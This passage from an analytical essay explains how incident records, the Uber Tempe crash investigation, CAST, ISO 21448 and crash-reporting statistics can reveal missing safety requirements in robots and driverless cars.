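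Tests often have the same omission. Engineers base test scenes on the conditions they expect, so if nobody thought about steam, the test chamber won't contain any. Automation helps only partly. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a program in which one language model generates awkward scenes for a robot, a second model critiques them, and a simulator runs them. The first model works from the robot's requirements and from descriptions of the robot and its surroundings. Its training data may cover hazards that those documents leave out, but a test can reveal such a hazard only if the simulator can produce it and the scoring registers the harm. Hodge and colleagues accept that a description of a robot's operating conditions may not capture every possible scenario.

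A condition that nobody anticipated can still cause an incident, and people can object to the outcome even if no document forbids it. Investigators can therefore use incident records to find requirements missing from the specification.

### Six steps, and an invented fleet

The work goes in this order:

1. Record outcomes separately from the completion of steps.
2. Reconstruct the episode from evidence of what the agent did and what conditions it met.
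3. Decide whether the agent complied with the procedure in force at the time.
4. Ask what would have had to be true for those steps to achieve the purpose.
5. Write the answer down as an assumption or a requirement.
6. Search past records for the same condition, including records of runs that ended well.

Suppose a company's fleet of inspection robots, like the one at the refinery, carries out 10,000 missions in a year. A mission fails its purpose if a vessel was over its pressure limit and staff did not find out in time. The company can't tell this from the robots' logs, so it determines outcomes from other evidence, such as relief valves that leave a mark when they open and readings technicians take by hand.

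| | Purpose achieved | Purpose missed | All missions | Share that missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step carried out | 9,552 | 48 | 9,600 | 0.5% |
| Some step missed or done wrongly | 388 | 12 | 400 | 3% |
| Total | 9,940 | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |

Compliant missions failed at a sixth of the rate of non-compliant ones, but they account for 48 of the 60 failures (80%) because they are 24 times as common. A manager who looks only at the failure rates may spend the whole budget on making the robots follow their checklist. If the two groups are otherwise alike, perfect compliance would lower the failure rate of the 400 non-compliant missions to 0.5%. They would then produce two failures instead of 12, reducing the total from 60 to 50.

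The groups may differ in ways other than compliance. Robots probably skip more steps on stormy nights, when gauges are also harder to read, and a robot that completed every step on such a night might still fail more than 0.5% of the time. In that case, better compliance would prevent fewer than ten failures. The way people investigate can also distort the comparison. An investigator who knows that a mission failed will look harder for a skipped step than one who has no reason to suspect a problem. To avoid this, the company could reconstruct a random sample of successful missions as carefully as it reconstructs the failures, ideally with investigators who don't know which missions failed.

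The success count also makes the robots look more reliable than they are. On most nights no vessel is over its limit, so there is no overpressure to miss. Those missions count as successes however badly the robot works, as with the storeroom robot whose door never opened. If a vessel exceeded its limit in only 200 of the 10,000 missions, the fleet's 60 misses are a 30% failure rate. The company should therefore record how many missions involved an overpressure as well as how many succeeded.

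To reconstruct the 60 failures, investigators would need the pictures, the robot's positions, the software's output for each picture and any messages to staff. They can't rely on the word "complete" in the log, because it also appeared in the refinery robot's log when the camera jammed.

Suppose the investigators find that in 30 of the 48 compliant failures, the software couldn't find the needle in the picture. The steps could only have worked if the picture of the dangerous vessel's gauge showed the reading. The investigators can write this down as an assumption, "the glass is clear", which somebody then has to monitor, or they can write a requirement, "report any gauge that the software can't read". The requirement also covers frost, dirt and a cracked lens, which nobody has reported yet.

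The fourth step has more than one true answer, because the steps would also have worked if the valve had not leaked or if a technician had happened to walk past. The search in the sixth step helps investigators choose between the candidates. Suppose 300 compliant missions included an unreadable picture, and 30 of them (10%) missed their purpose. Of the other 9,300 compliant missions, 18 (about 0.2%) missed theirs. An unreadable picture is evidently a good candidate. In the remaining 270 missions with an unreadable picture, staff were lucky that no vessel whose gauge couldn't be read was over its limit. A company that searched only its failures would have missed those 270 missions and counted 30 cases of the problem instead of 300.

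### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's recorded data to establish how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

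| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
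| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted paths from two things: an object's past positions and a goal that depended on its classification. In its simplest form, an estimate of speed needs two positions of the same object,

$$\hat v = \frac{x_k - x_{k-1}}{\Delta t},$$

where $x_k$ is the latest position, $x_{k-1}$ the one before it and $\Delta t$ the time between them. Whenever the classification changed, Uber's software discarded the earlier positions and started again. A woman walking steadily across the road therefore became a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software applied the usual goal for it. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane normally travel along the lane, so it predicted that she would do the same.

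The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. NTSB found that the design did not allow for people who cross elsewhere. However, NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, states that the software could still have predicted a person's path from their movement if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. The missing goal was therefore harmful because it coincided with unstable classifications and a rule that discarded her past positions.

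With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, meaning the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert her that the delay had begun. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the braking limits. The software was not supposed to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

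One can use these figures to compare the design rules. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away and travelling at 19.8 m/s. It could have stopped in that distance with a constant deceleration of

$$\frac{19.8^2}{2 \times 107} \approx 1.8 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

about a quarter of the limit. Even 3.9 seconds before impact, 2.7 m/s² would have been enough. At 1.2 seconds, by contrast, the car could not have reached its maximum permitted braking before the collision, because building up to 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced its speed by only about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6$ m/s, or 8 mph, beyond the slight slowing already under way. The one-second delay was the most startling rule in the design, but the failure to predict her path probably mattered more.

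### Who complied in Tempe

The software recorded no sensor or system failure and worked as designed, but the operator did not follow Uber's instructions. Uber required operators to watch the road and keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. This operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

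In the inspection company's table, this crash would fall under "some step missed or done wrongly", so an analyst who studied only failures despite compliance would miss it. It is better to classify each procedure separately, because the operator disobeyed sound instructions while the software followed a design that was missing requirements.

For the software's rules to have protected the pedestrian, several things had to be true.

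| Rule in the design | What had to be true |
|---|---|
| Discard past positions when the classification changes | A new classification means a new object, or changes are rare |
| Give pedestrians no goal away from crosswalks | Few people cross elsewhere, or the software classifies them steadily |
| Delay hard braking for a second | The alarm is false, or the operator takes over |
| Don't brake hard if a crash is unavoidable | The operator brakes instead |
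| Switch off Volvo's own collision systems while Uber's software drives | The software or the operator detects what Volvo's systems would have detected |

The last three rules depended on the same distracted person. Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for the last rule. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. But when Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, its emergency braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

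A search of Uber's earlier crashes would not have exposed the gap. The fleet had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. The Uber car hit something in only two, a bent post and a parked car. Someone who studied these records could reasonably have decided that the cars should brake less sharply, which would have supported the very rules that held back braking in Tempe. (This is an inference from the numbers, and NTSB draws no such connection.)

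The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between intersections. Uber's training prepared operators for jaywalkers. As with the false contact signal on the Mars Polar Lander, people in the organisation knew about the condition, but the design did not account for it. Operators could report unusual behaviour on a tablet in the car, which gave Uber a way to collect encounters that ended well. If Uber had searched those reports for such crossings, it might have found the missing requirement before anyone died.

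Uber later ran a revised version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before that time. This supports the explanation based on classification and path prediction. But Uber ran the test itself, and the new version contained other changes, so we can't tell how much each repair contributed.

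### CAST and the levels above the robot

*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, uses the term "root cause seduction" for stopping at a cause like the distracted operator. People like to find a single cause because it gives them an illusion of control, and they usually settle on operator error or a technical fault. They then fix the symptom but not the process that produced it, so similar accidents keep happening.

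CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a method for avoiding this. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it from the approach to accidents in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats safety as a problem of control. Each controller, which may be a program, a person, a company or a regulator, gives instructions to the level below, receives feedback and acts on a model of what is happening there. Accidents happen when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits.

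An analyst first identifies the harm and the limits that should have prevented it, then draws a diagram of the controllers and the links between them. For each controller, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. The analyst also looks for poor coordination between controllers and for changes that weakened the controls over time.

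One can arrange the NTSB's findings as a CAST analysis, though the NTSB did not present them that way. The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017. Little in her recent experience suggested that looking away was dangerous. Her managers had a camera pointed at her but did not properly use their tools to supervise operators. On the previous loop, the camera had recorded her looking down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. At the managers' level, the missing requirement was that someone check whether operators were watching the road.

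The state relied on the operator too. An order that Arizona's governor signed 17 days before the crash required companies to confirm that their cars could reach a minimal risk condition, but only if they tested with nobody inside. Companies that tested with a person on board didn't have to submit any statement. The state, the company and the software's designers all relied on the operator to be attentive, but none had a reliable way to check whether she was. An investigator who blamed only the operator would have missed this problem, and examining the software alone would have revealed only part of it.

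CAST takes time and skill that many organisations lack. In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, Wong (2021) considers it more effective than the usual analyses of medical incidents, which often focus on blaming frontline staff, but reports that hospitals struggle to find the time and knowledge for it. A company with thousands of minor incidents probably has to save CAST for a few of them. The long list of contributing conditions it produces may also leave the company unsure what to change first.

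Hindsight is a problem for any such method, including the six steps. Once a pedestrian has died, "allow for people who cross between intersections" looks like a requirement that no competent engineer could have missed. Investigators can guard against this by looking for evidence from before the accident that the requirement was foreseeable. Such evidence exists for Tempe, where Uber was already training its operators for jaywalkers.

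### ISO 21448 and its four areas

Car makers have a standard for hazards of this kind. The older standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448, which appeared in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality": hazards that arise because the specification or the system's performance is inadequate, even if nothing has broken. As Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain, it sorts the situations a car may meet into four areas:

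- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

The aim of the standard is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. According to Hodge and colleagues, it requires engineers to identify triggering conditions, and it distinguishes verification, which checks that the car handles known hazards properly, from validation, which looks for hazards that nobody has listed, for example by randomised simulation. Testing against a specification is closer to verification, so it can't be expected to reduce the risk in Area 3.

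A good incident investigation moves a situation from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful repair moves it to Area 1. For the inspection fleet, fogged glass was in Area 3 until investigators examined the 48 compliant failures. A new rule about unreadable gauges would move fogged glass to Area 1 if the rule works.

It isn't always clear who has to know about a situation for it to count as known. Uber's trainers would have classed a pedestrian who crosses between intersections as Area 2, but the part of the design that assigned goals didn't account for that situation. A company that keeps one shared list of known situations would be less likely to have this problem.

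The hazard may also come from a combination of conditions. Hodge and colleagues point out that an obstacle in a certain place may be dangerous only if other obstacles are in particular places too. In Tempe, the combination included a pedestrian beside a bicycle, a road without a crosswalk and an operator looking down. If an investigator records only "pedestrian outside a crosswalk", the company may test with a pedestrian whom the software classifies easily and wrongly conclude that it has fixed the problem.

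### What the public records capture

Uber gave the Tempe investigators its sensor data. Most outsiders will never get such data, so they have to work from public reports collected for other purposes.

The main federal source is a standing order that requires named companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA. It covers driverless cars and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that touches nothing still counts as involved if its driving contributed to another vehicle's impact. A crash is reportable only if the automated system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

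A company has five days to report a driverless car crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an impact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an air bag deployment or a vehicle that needs towing. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and so do some with less damage, such as a crash that involves no other vehicle. The rules for Level 2 systems are looser. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the current version for no longer requiring a report when a car with such a system needs towing but the crash meets none of the other criteria.

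The order took effect in June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April 2025, so it should remain in force until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* gives an expiry date of April 2026, which probably comes from the previous version, issued in April 2023. NHTSA has since published records of crashes up to 15 May 2026, after the expiry date Mondaq gives.

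The Tempe crash would have qualified, but many other incidents with driverless cars would not. A Waymo that stalled at a dark traffic light or stopped in front of an ambulance had no impact to report unless it contributed to someone else's crash. The same is true of the cars that passed stopped school buses or drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. NHTSA can investigate incidents without a crash, but it has to hear about them some other way.

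The reports also contain little information about causes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns that first reports may be incomplete because companies must file them before checking the facts. Companies must add any new information they receive, but they don't have to look for it. They can also ask the agency to keep three things confidential: the version of the automated system, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. Someone looking for a missing requirement needs all three, because the account helps to reconstruct the crash, the version identifies the procedure the car was following, and a crash inside the design domain suggests that the domain is based on a false assumption.

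California's Department of Motor Vehicles separately requires companies in its road-testing programme to submit a detailed report of each crash, covering the parties, the injuries and damage, and what happened. Many of the reported collisions are small. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found only slight damage in about three-quarters of the crashes it studied. But these reports don't cover dangerous episodes that involved no crash.

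City agencies record some of what the crash reports leave out. In filings, San Francisco's transport agency has described robotaxis that blocked fire stations and held up buses, light rail and streetcars. Several of the incidents that Tandon and colleagues collected come from such filings and from public hearings. Firefighters and bus drivers see the outcome directly, whatever the car's log contains, but they usually don't know why the car stopped. The number of complaints also depends on who was there, so a car that might prompt several by blocking a bus at rush hour prompts none on an empty street at 3 a.m.

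| Record | Events it captures | What an investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | Crashes that meet the order's criteria | The software's decisions, harm without an impact, miles driven |
| California's crash reports | Crashes, including many with slight damage | The software's decisions, harm without an impact |
| City complaints and filings | Obstruction and other trouble that people notice | What the car detected and why it acted |
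| A company's own logs | Steps, sensor data and software decisions | Harm to people outside the car |

The first of the six steps would be easier if a company's logs and a city's complaints were in the same place, but an investigator has to match them by time and location. NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each crash, which makes its data hard to match with a dated complaint. The data also lacks each company's mileage, which limits what anyone can conclude about crash rates.

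### Searching crash reports by computer

Reading hundreds of reports by hand is slow and prone to error, so Li and colleagues automated part of the work. From more than 600 California reports dating from April 2018 to January 2024, they kept the 322 crashes in which the car was in autonomous mode and exactly two parties were involved. Their program assigned each crash to one of NHTSA's 36 standard types, using details such as each vehicle's movement, relative position and change of speed. The researchers looked for cases the program had missed, revised its rules and ran it again until it worked well. It found 24 of the 36 types and classified 98.1% of the crashes correctly, or all but about six.

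If the researchers measured that accuracy on the same reports they had used to revise the rules, the program may do worse on new ones. But even a perfect classifier would be of limited use for finding missing requirements. It assigns each crash to a known type, and the types describe how the vehicles moved. A car that brakes for a real pedestrian and one that brakes for a shadow are assigned the same type if another car then hits them from behind, although only the second had a perception fault.

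Li and colleagues therefore examined two important groups of crashes more closely. For rear-end crashes, they looked for conditions that often occurred together and found links with the kind of traffic control, the location and the light, though they acknowledge that these links don't establish a cause. For intersection crashes, which tended to be more severe and had fuller descriptions, they traced chains of causes. The two main factors they identified were habitual traffic violations and people's expectations about how others would behave. The second is close to a missing requirement, because a driverless car can obey every rule at an intersection and still do something that the driver behind or across from it doesn't expect.

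Other researchers use language models to turn records into tests. Hodge and colleagues describe one system that builds dangerous scenes from crash reports and road diagrams. Another, called SERA, searches performance logs for patterns of failure and retrieves similar scenes from a database. This automates the sixth step and could save a great deal of time once somebody has identified the condition. But SERA can retrieve only scenes already in the database, so for an unfamiliar condition, an investigator may learn more from the reports it can't match.

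## How much incident records can show

After a company repairs a procedure, a few hundred missions without a failure are weaker evidence that the repair worked than they may seem. Suppose the inspection company adds its rule about unreadable gauges, and its robots then complete 600 missions without missing an overpressure. Before the repair, 0.5% of the missions in which a robot carried out every step still failed their purpose, so the company would have expected only about three failures in 600 missions even without the new rule.

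### What a clean run proves

If each mission fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean missions in a row is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

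$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate after 600 clean missions at 3/600, or 0.5%, which was the rate before the repair. A repair that did nothing would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing this record, so a company that checks many repairs this way will eventually approve a useless one.

Counting all missions also overstates the evidence for the repair, because the new rule makes no difference on a night when every gauge is readable. About one in 32 of the earlier missions included an unreadable picture, so 600 missions would include about 19. Under the old procedure, a tenth of such missions missed their purpose. If the repair were useless, all 19 would still go well with probability $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. In a dry month the robots might meet no fogged glass, and a clean record would then tell us nothing about the repair. Similarly,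 miles on open freeways couldn't establish that Waymo's June update had solved the problem of closed lanes, and the problem returned in the autumn.

The company could learn more by holding a test vessel above its pressure limit and fogging the gauge. The old procedure would fail that test every time, so a few passes by the new one would be better evidence than months of ordinary missions, at least for the kind of fog the staff produced.

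The rule of three also helps interpret real records. Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars in five metropolitan areas, and through June 2026 it counted no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of them. Its charts show a 100% reduction in such crashes in all three areas compared with human drivers.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's upper bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
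|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes there than people do. The Atlanta record is compatible with a rate higher than the human one, since a fleet with the human rate would have about a 15% chance of recording no serious crashes. Austin is borderline because its upper bound rises slightly above the human rate under a two-sided 95% interval, which is more common in published studies and replaces the 3 in the formula with about 3.7.

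Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers, whose rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$ is about 275 million. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, takes their paper as an argument for measuring safety by means other than side-by-side comparisons.

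Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. One of them, in Dallas in August, falls outside the published mileage, which leaves two in 271 million miles. That count is compatible with any rate up to about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human figure that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge fatalities separately. Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that it would take a billion miles.

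### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Even a long list of failures may leave out the kind that happens next. Suppose the inspection company sorts its 48 compliant failures by triggering condition, such as steam, frost or dirt, and gets 15 kinds, nine of which occurred only once. A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's uses the number of kinds that occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind.

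Take one failure off the list and look for its kind among the other 47. For 39 of the failures, the kind is still there. Each of the remaining nine would have surprised somebody who had seen only the other 47. The list therefore contains nine surprises in 48, and the Good–Turing estimate for the next failure is

$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{9}{48} \approx 19\%,$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds that occurred once and $n$ is the number of failures.

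The algebra supports the shortcut. If kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all failures in the long run, it occurs exactly once in $n$ failures with probability $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$, where $p_i$ is the probability that a failure is of kind $i$ and $n$ is the number of recorded failures. This is almost the same as the expected share of recorded failures whose kind occurred only once, so the observed share can serve as an estimate without knowing how many kinds there are. With only nine kinds that occurred once, though, the estimate could easily be off by several percentage points.

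The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. Suppose three of the nine kinds that occurred once were unusual ways for a gauge to become unreadable, such as a spider's web across the glass. An investigator who put every unreadable gauge in one group would have only six kinds that occurred once, and the estimate would fall to 12.5%. The broader grouping is more useful for a company that has adopted the rule "report any gauge that the software can't read", because the rule covers the spider's web too.

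The derivation assumes that failures are independent and that the mix of failure types stays the same. Failures in a fleet are often not independent. If a software fault made 12 robots fail in the same new way on one night, the list would grow to 60 failures while $N_1$ stayed at nine, and the estimate would drop to 15% even though the company had just been surprised. Counting the cluster as one failure avoids this. The seven Waymo cars that entered Bay Area road works on one day in May should also count as one.

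A software update or a new city changes the mixture. Waymo notes that the places in its data have no appreciable snowfall, but in July 2026 it announced plans for driverless operation in Denver, which gets plenty of snow. No matter how many miles Waymo has driven in Phoenix, its list of failures there can't show how many new kinds a Denver winter will add. The estimate also covers only the kinds of failure that somebody would record, and it doesn't measure how often failures happen or how much harm they do.

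### Harm that never reaches the record

If harm of kind $k$ happens $n_k$ times and each case has a probability $q_k$ of entering the record, its expected share of the record is roughly

$$\frac{n_k q_k}{\sum_j n_j q_j}.$$

A city might have 100 robotaxi crashes and 100 blocked streets in a year. If the record includes 95 of the crashes and five of the blocked streets, blocked streets make up half of the incidents but only 5% of the record.

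On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US Route 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. According to Waymo's crash report, as described in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, four vehicles passed the car safely. More than two minutes after it stopped, an SUV tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

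The crash is in the federal data, but Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes it because nobody made contact with the Waymo. The exclusion is reasonable, since police databases don't count a human driver whose vehicle nobody hit. But it leaves out some of the harm a car causes by stopping in the wrong place. When a Waymo in Miami blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes and other cars had to swerve around it, there was no crash to report. The incident became public because a passenger described it on Reddit.

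Haddad (2026), in *Letters to the Editor*, welcomes the evidence that Waymos have fewer serious accidents, but asks for the missing data on the times they freeze in the narrow streets of his Los Angeles neighbourhood, where often only one lane is passable.

The reports that companies do file can also leave out facts. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to read the written accounts in federal reports on automated driving systems (ADS) and compared them with the boxes companies had filled in on the same forms. In 237 of the 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police, and the account did not mention police. The accounts also left out the airbag in 20 of 112 crashes where one had deployed. In 26 crashes, the recorded areas of contact implied that the automated car had struck the other vehicle,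 but the model, given only the written account, identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang attributes this to the companies' framing, though the model's mistakes may explain part of it.

### How hindsight affects an investigation

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the reported ending as more likely than the others did.

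Knowing the outcome also changes how experts judge conduct. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. An investigator who reads about a death and then assesses a robot's procedure is in much the same position as those reviewers.

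Hindsight can make opposite rules look obvious, as two robotaxi cases show. After the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, it seemed obvious that a car should stay still once it has hit someone. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo. Understanding AI reports that the car braked but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. It now seems just as obvious that the Waymo should have moved. Understanding AI guesses that Waymo had made its software more cautious about moving because of what happened to Cruise. An investigator who tested each rule against the other case would find that neither is enough.

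### Striking incidents and the overall record

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. The fleet was growing, so the counts alone can't establish whether its driving got better or worse. That requires comparing the crashes with the miles driven in the same place and period. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles, but it divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California, a mismatch it acknowledges.

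The federal data doesn't include mileage, but Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so the two best comparisons cover only Waymo. One comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, and the other from Waymo.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes counted | Those a reasonable person would report to the police | Those in which anyone was hurt |
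| Waymo's rate per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| Human rate per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 82% lower |

Companies report minor scrapes that people don't, so the IIHS researchers had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but by only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher.

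Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the study compares a few dozen Waymo crashes with millions of human ones. This imbalance matters little, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. For 64 crashes, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 49 to 82, which corresponds to a crash rate 60% to 76% below the human one.

The judgement about which crashes to count matters more. Jang's results suggest that accounts leave out facts that would make a crash reportable, so the count of 64 may be too low. Even if that count doubled, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate. The human rate is also too low, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison, because it includes only crashes the police recorded and people fail to report about half of their crashes.

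Waymo's figures build on methods from its researchers' peer-reviewed papers, but the company chose those methods. Its injury crash rate for human drivers is nearly as high as IIHS's rate for all police-reported crashes by human drivers, even though many crashes injure nobody. This is partly because Waymo raises its human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be riskier. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, so Waymo's choices probably don't explain much of the result.

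Some of Waymo's safety advantage may come from having nobody in the car to injure. Among 167 of the more serious driverless crashes, Jang found that 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. The share rose to 44% when Jang counted only automated cars with a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure the severity of crashes, not their number. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed, which doesn't depend on whether anyone was inside, also fell by 82%.

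The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average driver includes drunk and distracted people, and that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. In New York, a group called Impact NYC compared Waymo with the city's for-hire drivers and reported that Waymo had a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller quotes this finding in his newsletter *Changing Lanes* and calls it wrong. Given Waymo's figures, it could be true only if for-hire drivers had serious crashes at less than a twentieth of the average driver's rate. That is hard to believe, but Impact NYC may have defined a serious crash differently.

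There is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the city streets they use. The comparison covers only Waymo's cars on surface streets, so the evidence doesn't extend to other companies or to freeways.

### How a safe fleet can have a real gap

The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association responded to the IIHS study by saying that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. He is right that crash rates should be judged this way, but one well-documented video can be enough to show that a procedure lacks a requirement.

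The crash rate is a sum over all the conditions a car meets:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_c f_c\,h_c,$$

where $f_c$ is how often per mile the car meets condition $c$, and $h_c$ is the chance that it crashes when it does. A gap in the procedure makes $h_c$ too high for one condition. If the condition is rare, or if the bad behaviour seldom ends in a collision, the sum hardly changes.

Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 50,000 miles, illegally passes one in ten of them, and injures a child in one of every 10,000 illegal passes. Over 271 million miles, a fleet of these cars would illegally pass more than 500 buses, but the expected number of injured children would be about 0.05. Waymo's record for that distance contains roughly 180 crashes with an injury, and nobody could detect so small an addition in that total. These rates are invented, but they show how Waymo can be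 right to cite a low crash rate while regulators are right to object to its conduct around buses.

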